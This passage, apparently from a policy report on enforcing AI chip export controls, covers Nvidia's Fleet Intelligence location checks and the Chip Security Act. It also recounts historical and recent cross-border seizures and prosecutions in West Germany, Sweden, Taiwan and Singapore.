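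*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 chips were already running the software when Nvidia announced its requirement for foreign cloud companies on 30 November 2026. That is a modest number, since Company-1, the buyer in the Super Micro case, alone spent enough to acquire roughly 45,000 to 71,000 chips, based on the estimates used earlier for its electricity needs. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for companies that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

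The software can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but Nvidia supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Location reports from Hopper chips therefore come without cryptographic proof of which chip sent them. According to version 1.1 of Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, operators also assign their own machines to "compute zones" such as a data centre or a country, so the zone shown on the dashboard is the customer's claim. For export enforcement, Nvidia or an auditor would have to compare it with the measured delay.

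### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering whether to make such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version six days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the office of Bill Huizenga, its lead sponsor in the House. The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

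The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to put it in the final package, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package and the president still had to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

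The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Site inspections or sworn statements from companies could satisfy the bill in place of timed replies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The law's effect therefore depends largely on the rules that Commerce writes. If the department accepted sworn statements alone, the law would add little to the end-user promises that buyers already make.

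The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Nvidia did not comment on his account. Nvidia's decision in November to require location software makes it hard to argue that the whole idea is infeasible, though the industry could still fairly say that nobody has tested it at scale against owners who want to cheat.

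### Objections and replies

Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it argued that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The concern is that hackers might find any hidden way into a chip, and that a remote off switch would be a tempting target. Supporters reply that a timed check requires neither a backdoor nor an off switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (restricting a chip's operation by location).

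That answers the objection to this bill, but not the worry that a later one will go further. IAPS discusses disabling or slowing chips that fail a check, and Foster plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips verify an operating licence before they can connect. A company that opposes remote control therefore has some reason to be wary of this bill, even if the bill itself is harmless.

Chinese officials have the same suspicion. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote-shutdown risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denies that its chips contain any such controls. Chinese distrust of smuggled chips doesn't hurt the United States, and might even reduce demand for them. Distrust matters more for licensed sales and for buyers in other countries, who could start to wonder what else American chips report. The best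 available response is an open, published method that outsiders can inspect. To allow such inspection, Nvidia has released the part of its software that runs on customers' machines.

Privacy advocates can cite the Clipper Chip as a precedent. It was a 1990s US government proposal for encryption hardware with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025) that a delay check would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip and only roughly where it is. That is true of the delay check alone, but Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily the customer uses each chip, which a cloud company might reasonably not want its supplier to know. A regulator that wants only locations could require a separate, smaller program.

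Sellers also fear that buyers will turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers. Richard Rudometkin, whose American company sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new export rules already add compliance work for honest customers, but he would adopt the software if it helped them get approval. Malaysian buyers have needed licences since November 2026, and the most promising bargain seems to be for BIS to offer quicker decisions to those who accept location checks, so that the checks help legitimate sales.

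Owners may also try to defeat the check by interfering with the network, the landmarks or the chip itself. Delaying replies does not help them, because it makes the chip look farther away. Stronger attacks take money and skill, and IAPS thinks a register would make large-scale deception too difficult or expensive for most non-state groups, though this is an informed judgement rather than a test result. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's key. They propose recognising each chip by characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates software checks as feasible in the near term but says that strongly tamper-resistant hardware still needs research.

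The most serious weakness of compulsory location checks for current enforcement is that they are hard to apply to chips already sold. Nvidia could send out new firmware, the built-in software that operates a chip, but the owner has to install it, and a smuggler will not. The H100s and H200s in the California and Houston cases belong to the generation without attestation in Fleet Intelligence. Compulsory checks would therefore apply mainly to chips that Nvidia has not yet sold.

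Even new chip models cannot report their location while they are offline, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly had servers repacked for China before the buyer ever used them. The remedy is to require buyers to connect their chips by a deadline. If the deadline were, say, 60 days after delivery, servers that vanished in May 2025 would have shown up as missing in July, five months before the BIS inspection. A buyer could still say that its data centre was not ready, but BIS would know which crates to ask about and could demand that the buyer return a few of the chips or start them up in front of an inspector.

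Location checks cannot detect a Chinese company renting chips remotely from a data centre in Malaysia, because the chips are where their owner said they would be.

### A failed check is a tip

If a chip answers a landmark in Hong Kong within 1 ms, it is within 100 km of that city, and all the land in that circle counts as China or Macau under the EAR. Advanced chips need a licence to go to either, so the reply is strong evidence of diversion unless a licence covers the chip. A slow or missing reply is weaker evidence, because it might be due to smuggling, a broken cable or the owner's bankruptcy.

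Ordinary chip failures could soon trigger more alerts than BIS has staff to investigate. If 100,000 chips were monitored and 1 percent failed for ordinary reasons in a year, BIS would receive 1,000 alerts, about as many as the end-use checks it completed annually in the mid-2020s. Chips in one building tend to fail together, so there would be fewer sites to visit than alerts, and officials could start with those where hundreds of chips had stopped reporting at once. Even so, AI Frontiers notes that BIS may struggle to act on the alerts without more staff.

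According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*, Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a chip that turns up in China, but Nvidia could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there. Investigators would be able to find the last declared owner in the register, perhaps a company in Malaysia with more servers still in its warehouse. BIS can refuse that company's next licence without leaving Washington, but it has to persuade Malaysian officers to hold the remaining servers.

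## Turning a tip into a seizure in another country

When American investigators learn that diverted servers are in a foreign warehouse, they have to ask that country's officers to hold the servers before they leave. A ship may be in port or a plane on the ground for only a few hours. US agencies developed many of their methods for this work in the 1980s, while trying to keep computers out of the Soviet Union. In November 1983 they had a VAX-11/782 computer stopped in Hamburg, but only after a judge had refused to allow a search.

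### The steps from tip to seizure

A tip usually goes from one customs service to another, because customs officers work at the port and can open cargo. On the American side, the sender is often an attaché from Homeland Security Investigations, the federal agency that inherited the old US Customs Service's investigations. An attaché is an investigator at an embassy who works with local police and customs. BIS's export control officers can also pass on tips. The work typically follows six steps:

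1. The American agency confirms what the goods are and checks whether a licence covers them.
2. The attaché gives local customs the ship or flight, the container or waybill number, the names of the parties, the departure time and the reasons for suspicion.
3. Local officers look for a ground in their own law, such as a false declaration or a missing export permit.
4. They detain the goods on their own authority if the law lets them, or ask a judge for a warrant.
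5. They unload and open the crates, photograph the contents and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records.
6. A court or the customs service decides whether to confiscate the goods, return them to the maker, hand them to the United States or release them to the owner.

Evidence that is enough to stop a shipment is often too weak or too secret to use in court. An informant's report may persuade a customs officer who has worked with the requesting country's attaché for years, but a judge will want written evidence that the owner can later challenge. Governments therefore use two channels. To stop the goods in time, officers have to use a customs mutual assistance agreement, which lets one customs service ask another to share records or watch a shipment, sometimes within hours. Evidence for a criminal trial usually goes through a mutual legal assistance treaty, which connects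 justice ministries and can take months.

If a prosecutor wants to use the seized goods as evidence, officers need a record of everyone who has held them since the seizure. With AI servers, officers should also start up a few machines early on to check that they aren't dummies, because seizing dummies would warn the smugglers while the real servers travelled elsewhere.

### Operation Exodus

The Hamburg tip came while the US Customs Service, then part of the Treasury, was putting far more effort into policing exports. In January 1982 it launched Operation Exodus to intercept illegal technology shipments and break up the networks behind them. The Defense Department provided $28 million in emergency funding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Russians Sweating’* (1985). By April 1985, Exodus had led to the confiscation of nearly 4,000 shipments, together worth more than $250 million.

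The seized shipments were worth about $63,000 on average, so most were worth far less than the VAX, which the newspaper valued at $1.5 million. The total included goods that foreign officers seized, such as an American sonar device in Japan.

Customs was better placed than the Commerce Department to run such a programme. In the early 1990s GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained that Customs could investigate overseas and search without a warrant at ports and borders, while Commerce could do neither. But only Commerce could impose administrative penalties such as civil fines.

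The two agencies also argued over which technologies were still sensitive and which were obsolete. President Reagan largely settled this by giving the Defense Department the final say in reviewing technology exports. Such a disagreement can cause a request abroad to fail, because a foreign officer needs a definite answer on whether the goods are controlled before holding up a ship's cargo. The American list was so broad that some answers could be embarrassing. An industry lobbyist told the Los Angeles Times that the list had until recently covered Speak and Spell, a children's toy, because it contained a microprocessor.

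Exodus relied on attachés to take its tips to foreign customs services. In *Letter to Gerhard Stoltenberg from Donald T. Regan* (1983), the US Treasury secretary thanked West Germany's finance minister, whose ministry oversaw German customs, for the Hamburg operation. Regan wrote that the US Customs attaché's office in Bonn received German help "on a daily basis" in many kinds of investigation, though a thank-you letter was bound to be generous. Daily contact helped when a request arrived with a day's notice, because the German officers already knew who was asking and how reliable earlier tips had been.

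The programme continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to an account by the State Department's International Information Programs, it was still operating after September 2001, but had by then shifted its focus to other threats.

### Seven hours in Hamburg

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a Massachusetts company, made the VAX-11/782, a two-processor version of its VAX-11/780 minicomputer. One left New York legally for South Africa, where it changed owners several times before it was shipped towards the Soviet Union.

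Investigators accused Richard Müller, a West German businessman, of arranging the shipment. Time reported that he had been on a government list of barred high-technology customers since 1981. Between then and 1983, he bought two VAX-11/780s from DEC's West German subsidiary through a company he controlled, Deutsche Integrated Time. Those machines later went missing. A seller that checked only the name on the order would have seen the company's name instead of his.

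Time's *Last-Minute Bust in Hamburg* describes what happened when the South African shipment reached Europe. American officials told their West German colleagues that a Swedish container ship, the *Elgaren*, was carrying contraband for the Soviet Union. The ship was due in Hamburg the next day for a seven-hour stop. After it docked, a Hamburg judge refused to issue a search warrant because he found the evidence insufficient. Three appeal judges reversed his decision while the ship was still in port. German customs detained the equipment on 9 November.

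According to Regan's letter, the equipment was travelling "in violation of U.S. law", but a German judge could not order a search for that reason alone. West German officers could investigate a possible offence under their country's own CoCom controls, but they still had to convince the court that one was taking place. The VAX was a standard commercial product that universities and companies bought in large numbers. This one was contraband because of its destination, and a smuggler takes care to keep the real destination out of the shipping papers.

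The delay was dangerous because both court decisions and the search had to fit into the same seven hours:

first ruling + appeal + finding and unloading the container < 7 hours.

If each ruling had taken two hours, for example, customs would have had three hours left to reach a container that might be under others. Germany would have lost its power over the cargo soon after the *Elgaren* sailed. A foreign merchant ship in port is subject to the port state's law, but on the high seas other countries generally need permission to board it from the state whose flag it flies, in this case Sweden.

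An earlier tip would have helped, and so would a request the court could consider before the ship arrived. Some customs laws let officers hold suspect goods for a day or two without a judge's approval, which removes most of the time pressure. But officers acting on a mistaken tip can then hold an honest trader's goods before any court has looked at the evidence.

The United States had the VAX back within weeks, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger put it on public display in December. Tech Monitor, relaying a New York Times report, says the Defense Department later received the computers that West Germany had seized and traded them to the Air Force for an old IBM 4341, which the department used to track export licences for sensitive goods.

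Enforcement had mixed results. The Los Angeles Times reported that the VAX was part of a much larger consignment, estimated at 30 tons, and that US intelligence sources believed the rest had enabled the Soviet Union to manufacture high-grade semiconductors. Müller also got away. By April 1985 the United States and West Germany had indicted him, and investigators thought he was living in South Africa.

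### The crates in Helsingborg

More of the computer turned up in Sweden, where the press called the case *containeraffären*, the container affair. *Computer probe* (1983), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, says Swedish police and customs had been watching four crates in the port of Helsingborg since the weekend of 19 November. On the Monday, officers detained the equipment an hour before it was due to leave, according to *Sweden deciding whether computer goes back to US* (1983) in The Christian Science Monitor.

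Sweden was neutral and had stayed out of CoCom, so its officers could not rely on controls like West Germany's. Neither newspaper gives the legal basis for the hold, but it cannot have been Sweden's rules on reexporting foreign technology, which Sweden adopted more than two years later. Without such rules, customs officers generally need an ordinary offence, such as a false declaration, or a law on exporting military equipment.

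If Sweden used its rules on military equipment, much would have depended on how officials described the computer. The Christian Science Monitor called it "a complete US missile guiding system", and The Press said it could guide nuclear missiles. But the VAX was a general-purpose machine that could also run a payroll. A country that wants to help can accept the more alarming description, although a court might later reject it.

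American officials said Sweden was still considering whether it could return the equipment. Sweden had no automatic duty to do so. The buyer had presumably paid for the equipment, and a country that stops goods under its own law normally uses that law to decide who should have them.

The two seizures also gave investigators new leads. By 23 November two American agents had arrived in South Africa, where the police commissioner said the two countries were running separate investigations but staying in contact. In February 1984 Swedish officers raided a garage outside Stockholm. The Christian Science Monitor's *Swedish newspaper says data on NATO jet in seized tapes* reported a Swedish newspaper's claim that stolen tapes found there held top-secret data on NATO's Tornado fighter aircraft. Security police sources confirmed only that officers had taken some tapes.

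### How Sweden got a law it could use

For two years after the Helsingborg seizure, the Swedish government resisted writing American-style controls into law. In a 1988 article on Soviet technology spying, *En svensk tiger inte alltid*, von Braun recalls an October 1985 seminar where a senior official, Carl-Johan Åberg, argued that a neutral state could not join the other Western countries in controlling technology exports. Åberg also argued that companies should keep track of their own products. But on 27 February 1986 the government adopted an ordinance to control the reexport of foreign high technology.

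Other neutral countries acted at about the same time. A note to the English translation of the ordinance, *Sweden* (1986), lists a Swiss ordinance of 16 December 1985 on the same subject and an Austrian law. The change was potentially large. Von Braun cites a British institute's estimate that Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Finland had earlier supplied about 20 percent of the Soviet Union's technology imports.

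The best description of how the Swedish rules worked is in *Teknikembargot mot öststaterna*, a January 1990 parliamentary motion by Gahrton and Norberg, two Green Party members who wanted to abolish the arrangement. They say that from July 1986 Sweden treated breaches of American export rules on its territory as breaches of its own rules. As opponents, they had reason to make the arrangement sound subservient. Still, such a rule would have given a customs officer in Helsingborg a Swedish offence that covered an American computer on its way to Moscow, which he lacked in 1983.

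Sweden had a commercial reason to change its policy. According to Gahrton and Norberg, the United States had limited what advanced technology Swedish companies could buy. After the new rules, the Pentagon took Sweden off its list of risky countries, and von Braun reports that Swedish firms could expect faster decisions and more advanced products. American officials were disappointed that the ordinance did not cover Sweden's own technology. A Soviet trade official complained that it conflicted with Swedish neutrality.

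BIS is applying similar pressure by tying chip licences under the five-country rule partly to each government's own enforcement. The Swedish case suggests that such pressure can produce a usable law, but the law came more than two years after the crates arrived in Helsingborg. This kind of pressure is therefore of little help in stopping a shipment that is about to leave.

### Stopping the goods or following them

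In 1982, investigators let a shipment of American computers travel through Canada to West Germany before stopping it. The Arizona Republic (1982) reports that authorities learned in June that trucks were taking the computers to a company in Canada. The company stored them until it had Canadian export permits, then shipped them to West Germany, where German customs officers and the US customs attaché were watching. On 6 July the authorities diverted the shipment from its route to Switzerland, and German customs seized it. It consisted of four complete computer systems in 41 pieces, worth $400,000.

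The timing of the seizure made legal sense. Pat O'Brien, the head of Operation Exodus, explained that it was legal to ship the computers to West Germany but not to Switzerland, which took no part in the controls. If German customs had seized them on arrival, the owner could have argued that they were where they were allowed to be. If the officers had waited until the computers crossed the Swiss border, they would have needed Switzerland's help. It is often best to stop a shipment in the last country willing and able to act, once the smugglers' actions have shown where it is going.

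Following the goods can also reveal people who do not appear in the original sale. US Customs Commissioner William von Raab said in July 1982 that prosecutions were pending in the United States and Canada. MLPI Business Systems of Phoenix was under investigation and denied wrongdoing. In 1984 a Boston grand jury indicted MLPI, a Canadian named Leslie Klein and ten other defendants over computer equipment that allegedly went east through Canada, West Germany and Switzerland. The Los Angeles Times describes the same route but does not say whether the indictment covered the 1982 shipment.

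The main argument for stopping goods at once is that officers may lose them. Each border brings in a new customs service that has to receive the tip, agree to help and find the right container. If each one manages this with probability *q*, the chance of keeping control through *n* countries is roughly

*q*ⁿ.

If investigators had a 90 percent chance of keeping hold of the goods in each country, they would lose about 27 percent of shipments that passed through three countries, even though every partner was quite reliable.

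They took that risk with the sonar device that ended up in Japan. A small oil-drilling company in Louisiana bought it in New Hampshire and exported it legally to Norway. US Customs agents then tracked it through a series of illegal shipments. Its container was labelled "equipment for oil prospecting" in the Swedish port of Gothenburg, but "ship parts" by the time it reached Osaka. Japanese customs seized the $310,000 device there in the autumn of 1984, at its last stop before the Soviet Union. The false label probably made the seizure easier, since a wrong description is an offence under most countries' customs laws, whether or not the country controls sonar.

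Whether to follow a shipment depends on how much investigators expect to learn. They should let it continue only if

expected value of later seizures and evidence > chance of losing the goods × harm if they get through.

Nobody can put exact numbers on this, but the formula helps in deciding whether to follow a shipment of AI servers or stop it. If price is used as a crude measure of harm, following a $30 million load with a 20 percent chance of losing it carries an expected loss of $6 million. To justify that, it would have to lead to a good deal more than one arrest. For a test shipment of two servers worth about $560,000, the same chance gives an expected loss of $112,000. So it makes sense to follow a small early shipment to find the route and the people, and to stop a large one at the first opportunity.

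Investigators can sometimes avoid the choice by removing the goods and letting the container continue. Prosecutors accused Charles McVey, a California businessman, of flying a Soviet-bound computer to Mexico City in a private plane and putting it on a jet to Amsterdam. During the jet's scheduled stop in Houston, US customs agents replaced the computer with sand, which went on to the Space Institute in Moscow. Von Raab said his agents had intercepted scores of shipments and substituted sand or dog food.

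Replacing a container's contents protects the technology while investigators watch who collects the container, but it works only until someone opens it. McVey fled the country and was still a fugitive in 1985. The switch in his case was easier because the plane had landed in Texas, where American agents could act without a foreign government's permission. In Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok, local officers would have to make the switch or allow it, and their law would have to let them send on a container they knew had false papers.

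### Acting in time today

A request succeeds only if the tip identifies a particular shipment, the other country is willing to help, its law gives officers grounds to act, and they have enough time. If each condition held 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 41 percent of the time. In practice, they tend to occur together, because a willing government can pass laws and train its officers to respond quickly. In Hamburg, the first three conditions were met, but the seizure was still in doubt for hours.

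Authorities may have even less time to stop AI servers, which are valuable enough to send by air. A cargo flight from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong takes about four hours and needs no stopover where a cooperative customs service could inspect the cargo. The last chance to stop the shipment is usually at the freight warehouse or the departure airport. If the goods leave by road, local officers may need to know which truck is carrying them and which border post it will use.

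American officials can do much of the work before they have a tip. They can agree with their counterparts on a contact who answers at night, what information a request must contain, and a short technical description of the main server models that a judge can understand. They can ask Nvidia and the server makers to agree to confirm serial numbers within an hour. They can also find out whether local customs can hold goods briefly without a warrant.

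None of this provides a legal basis for a seizure, however. When Taiwanese authorities seized AI servers in 2026, they had to find one in their own law.

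## Seizures and prosecutions under the transit country's own law

Courts in Taiwan and Singapore apply their own criminal law, not the EAR, so officers there who want to act against a diversion look for a related offence under local law. They can often find one, because a buyer who intends to send servers to China usually has to lie to get them. Lying to the supplier can be fraud, and forging documents to support the lie or making a false customs declaration is an offence almost everywhere. Any of the supplier's staff who helped may have committed breach of trust, which means betraying an employer's interests.

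### Why strategic-goods laws fit AI servers badly

Most trading countries also license some exports themselves, under laws on strategic goods. Many base their lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty countries that succeeded CoCom. Those lists judge a computer mainly by its speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter in scientific simulation, whereas AI models mostly use much shorter ones. Nvidia rates a server with eight of its B300 chips at only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The Wassenaar formula multiplies that by 0.9 for this type of processor:

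0.9 × 10 = 9 weighted teraflops.

An older server with eight H100s scores about 245, above the threshold of 70, although it is much slower at AI work. Under the EAR, each B300 chip exceeds the main TPP threshold several times over.

A government can control the newer servers by adding them to its own list or by using a catch-all clause, which requires a permit for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that they are meant for a dangerous use. But catch-all clauses mostly concern weapons, so officers need some evidence about the final user, which smugglers hide.

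### The Keelung case

On 20 May 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, searched 12 places and arrested three people over Super Micro servers containing Nvidia chips. The Straits Times' *Taiwan seeks to detain three in Nvidia chip smuggling crackdown* called it Taiwan's first such crackdown. The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that sells servers.

The suppliers' rules were stricter than those of many sellers. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), a buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, name the final user and agree not to resell. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro also had to inspect the site. Flying Tiger ordered 130 servers and said it would run them in space rented from Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-centre company.

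Prosecutors say that Flying Tiger's head and its president, both surnamed Chen, had been planning since February 2025 to resell servers for profit. The inspectors visited Chief Telecom on 10 September. The rented space did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for the order, and Flying Tiger allegedly used a price quotation as if it were a lease. By the method used earlier for Company-1, with the power rating assumed there for B200 servers, 130 machines would need about

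130 × 14.3 kW × 1.3 ≈ 2.4 megawatts.

The supplier could have asked the landlord, Chief Telecom, whether it had that much power to spare, but the answer might not have been reliable. Prosecutors accuse one of the defendants, a project manager there surnamed Tsai, of helping to make the tenancy look real.

Prosecutors also accuse people at the suppliers. They say Lin, a Super Micro sales manager, explained the review process to Flying Tiger so that it could prepare its papers. Chang, a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, allegedly hid the shortage of space and asked Nvidia to approve the order before the review was complete. Prosecutors say Lu, the chief executive of the distributor Albatron, put up purchase money, which kept Super Micro from examining where Flying Tiger's funds came from. Wang, a second Super Micro sales manager, allegedly learned that the servers were going to China and took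 a share of the proceeds instead of reporting it. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, the two Super Micro managers earned bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000 on the sales.

Super Micro delivered 2 servers, then 64, then another 64. United Daily News' *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* gives the movements that prosecutors allege:

| Export from Taiwan, 2026 | Servers | Route |
|---|---|---|
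| 20 January | 16 | Directly to China |
| 30 January | 26 | Through Indonesia |
| 2 and 24 February | 24 | Through Indonesia |
| After the third delivery | 8 | Through Japan and Hong Kong |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 | Declared for Japan |

The first four rows add up to the 74 servers that reached Chinese buyers.

### How customs stopped the last 56

When Flying Tiger tried to send the last 56 servers to Japan, Taiwan's customs administration demanded an export permit for strategic high-tech goods. Yu, the head of a customs clearance company, allegedly applied for one with false information, which exposed the scheme, according to United Daily News.

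Other reports give a different account of how the case began. United Daily News' *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤：有一定程序非我說了算* says that Taiwan's Coast Guard discovered the server trade by chance while investigating drug smuggling. Liberty Times reporter 林 (2026) says only that prosecutors had received intelligence, in *狂撈5.6億！搭載輝達高階晶片AI伺服器偷賣中國 3人收押禁見*. The accounts also differ on whether customs or the Coast Guard seized the 56 servers. They are consistent if the Coast Guard had a lead, the permit demand kept the goods in Taiwan, and the Coast Guard then seized them on the prosecutors' orders, but nobody has published a full sequence of events.

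A spokesperson for the prosecutors told Bloomberg in May that they had begun the case independently and that it had no direct link to the American indictment over Super Micro servers. The spokesperson said it would take further investigation to determine whether the two cases were connected in some other way. So the best-documented seizure of AI servers by a transit country apparently did not start with an American tip.

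By demanding a permit, customs could hold the servers until the exporter produced a document, without having to convince a judge that they were going to China. This solved the problem that nearly let the VAX leave Hamburg in 1983. The exporter also then had to make claims that officials could check. But five earlier shipments had left, one of them directly for China, and none of the accounts explains why customs asked for a permit only at the sixth. Earlier declarations may have disguised the goods, since prosecutors alleged in May that the suspects planned to swap and relabel them on paper. If so, a permit rule works only when exporters describe their goods correctly or someone opens the crates.

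### Eight defendants or nine, 50 servers or 56

Prosecutors searched again on 29 June and 24 July, each time moving closer to the suppliers. United Daily News' *涉嫌助高階AI伺服器非法售往中國 全球AI伺服器霸主輝達張姓經理收押* reports that the June searches led to the detention of the two Super Micro managers and Lu, and the July search to Chang's. By then the court had ordered seven people detained. Super Micro denied reports that officers had raided its Taiwan office and said it was cooperating, according to Focus Taiwan's *Supermicro says Taiwan office not raided, cooperating with export probe* (2026). Taiwanese law generally limits detention before an indictment to four months, so prosecutors were under pressure to move quickly, and they filed the indictment on 24 August.

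News reports give either eight or nine defendants because there are two sets of charges. Eight people face charges of breach of trust and forgery over the servers. They are Chang, Lin, Lu, Tsai, Yu, Flying Tiger's president and two men named Wang, one from Super Micro and the other from a trading company. Prosecutors accuse the ninth, surnamed Ho, who runs an electronics company, of issuing false invoices that helped drain about NT$39 million from Albatron. They charged Lin and Lu over those invoices too, under the Securities and Exchange Act. Flying Tiger's head, who is still wanted, is not among the nine. Prosecutors say he received more than $21.2 million from the resales.

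The August indictment put the number of servers seized at 56, which is consistent with the approximate counts given in May. The prosecutors' spokesperson had then spoken of "somewhere in the neighbourhood of 50 servers", and Taiwanese reporters had written of more than 50, worth over NT$560 million. The 56 do not include a separate group of 50 servers that went to China through Indonesia.

### Charging the supplier's employee

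Breach of trust is an unusual charge for smuggling. Under Taiwan's Criminal Code, prosecutors must prove that someone who managed another party's affairs violated his duties, intending either an unlawful gain or harm to that party, and damaged that party's property or other interests. In Chang's case, the allegedly injured party is Nvidia, and because the servers had been paid for, the damage must be something other than lost payment. World Journal's *Nvidia員工涉轉賣高階伺服器 基檢：無官員關切* reports that prosecutors say the defendants harmed both companies' interests and reputations.

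Nvidia does not agree that Chang wronged it. It told Taiwanese officials that it disagreed with the charges, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. The officials replied that they had no role in the proceedings, and the Keelung prosecutors said that no Taiwanese official had contacted them about the investigation. Nvidia also said in a statement that it had investigated and "found no indication that our employee knew of the alleged diversion effort". This could help the defence, because an employer's view bears on whether the employee broke his duties. But Nvidia has its own interest in the case, because if its manager did know, American investigators would have reason to ask what the company should have known.

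The Keelung District Court held its first preparatory hearing on 16 October. Chang said the charges rested on a misunderstanding of his job, because the approval followed a procedure and he did not make many of the decisions alone. At a second hearing in mid-November, Tsai also denied wrongdoing. United Daily News' *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reported that he compared Chief Telecom's role to a landlord's and said customers often move servers. Lu has admitted the offence, and prosecutors asked the court to be lenient with him. They want sentences of five years for Chang, the two Super Micro managers and the trader Wang, three years for Tsai and Flying Tiger's president, and 18 months for Yu. The court has not ruled on any of the charges.

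Nobody faces a charge of illegally exporting strategic goods, although the servers were held up because they lacked a permit. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act reserves prison mainly for unlicensed exports to certain restricted destinations. In the mid-2020s, the restrictions on China covered chip-making equipment but few other goods. Most other breaches carried fines or a temporary ban on trading. These lighter penalties probably made forgery and breach of trust more attractive charges, even though they describe the harm less directly.

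### Singapore's fraud case

In Singapore, prosecutors charge buyers with deceiving the companies that sold them the servers. Police and customs officers arrested nine people in raids in February 2025, and prosecutors charged three of them on 27 February. Aaron Woon and Alan Wei were officers of the Aperia group of companies, and Li Ming, a Chinese national, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. The first charges against Woon and Wei concerned server purchases worth about $250 million, and those against Li concerned purchases worth about $140 million, according to CNA's *S$55 million Good Class Bungalow seized in connection with Nvidia chip movement* (2026).

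Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, Aperia falsely told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of its own companies would be the end user of the servers. Singapore had traced servers as far as Malaysia. The law and home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the government did not know for certain whether they had gone further, according to CNA's *2 men charged with fraud over alleged movement of Nvidia chips*.

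That gap matters less for a fraud charge than it would in an export case. If Aperia dishonestly told Dell that it would use the servers itself and then passed them to someone else, the statement was false whether the servers ended up in Johor or Shanghai. Prosecutors can prove the case largely from emails and sales records in Singapore and from the suppliers. The maximum sentence for fraud is 20 years, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore police block disposal of S$55M Good Class Bungalow* (2026), the same as for a wilful breach of the American controls.

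Prosecutors later charged Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. In July they charged four companies, added money-laundering charges and stopped the sale of a house worth about S$55 million ($42 million). They allege that Wei bought the house with more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

On 12 November, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two more companies. The charges concern 917 servers that Shi's companies acquired from Aperia in 41 transactions. Prosecutors treat those servers as the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud, and say the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe this. This approach lets prosecutors pursue people further along the supply chain who never spoke to Dell or Super Micro.

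The 917 servers cost a little over $100 million, or about $110,000 each, compared with $281,000 for an H100 server in the Lui case, so some were probably less powerful. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* notes that the authorities do not claim that every server contained Nvidia processors.

Twenty-one months after the first charges, there was still no verdict. In July, lawyers for Wei and the Aperia companies said their clients would contest all the charges, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. The lawyers asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time and said the transactions had to comply with several countries' rules. This may be a reasonable defence to a charge of breaking a complicated export rule, but it is weaker against a charge of lying about who would use a server, unless the defendants can show that they used the term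 "end user" differently from their suppliers.

The fraud approach depends on the supplier's paperwork. If the supplier never asks about end users, prosecutors have no false answer to charge. If the supplier's staff knew the truth, the defence can argue that the buyer deceived nobody, and prosecutors may need something like Taiwan's breach-of-trust charge. A company that bought servers honestly and decided a year later to resell them did not lie when it bought them. The resale may have broken US law, but perhaps no Singapore law. A written promise to report any later transfer would help, because a false report would then be a new false statement.

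### Malaysia's permit rule

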